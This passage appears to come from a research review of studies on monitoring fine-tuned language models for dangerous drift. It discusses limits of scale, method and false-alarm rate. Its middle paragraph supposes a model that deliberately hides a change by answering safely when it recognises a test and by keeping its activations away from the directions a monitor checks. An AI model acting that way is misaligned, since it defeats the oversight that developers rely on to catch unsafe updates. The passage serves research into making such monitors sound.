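The studies by Duan, Nghiem and colleagues, Raju, Zhu and colleagues, and Kaplan used models with at most 14 billion parameters, so none tested a frontier-scale model. Larger models might drift differently, and thresholds may not transfer to them, since Nghiem and colleagues' monitor failed on a 14-billion-parameter model before it was recalibrated. Most of the evidence also comes from supervised fine-tuning, usually with LoRA, so it provides little information about long reinforcement-learning runs.

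None of these five studies tested a model that was deliberately hiding a change. Such a model could answer safely during a behavioural test, and its activations might also avoid the directions that a monitor checks. Nghiem and colleagues leave hidden backdoors and models that recognise evaluations to future work, and Kaplan's questions were easy to recognise as tests.

The false-alarm rate in ordinary use is unknown too. Almost half of the checkpoints in Nghiem and colleagues' main test were dangerous, while a developer's routine updates are probably dangerous much less often. If one checkpoint in 1,000 were dangerous, a false-alarm rate of 2% would produce about 20 false alarms for every real problem. The actual rate might be lower, since all five false alarms in the test came from runs that later became dangerous. Measuring it would require a trial on a long series of ordinary updates.
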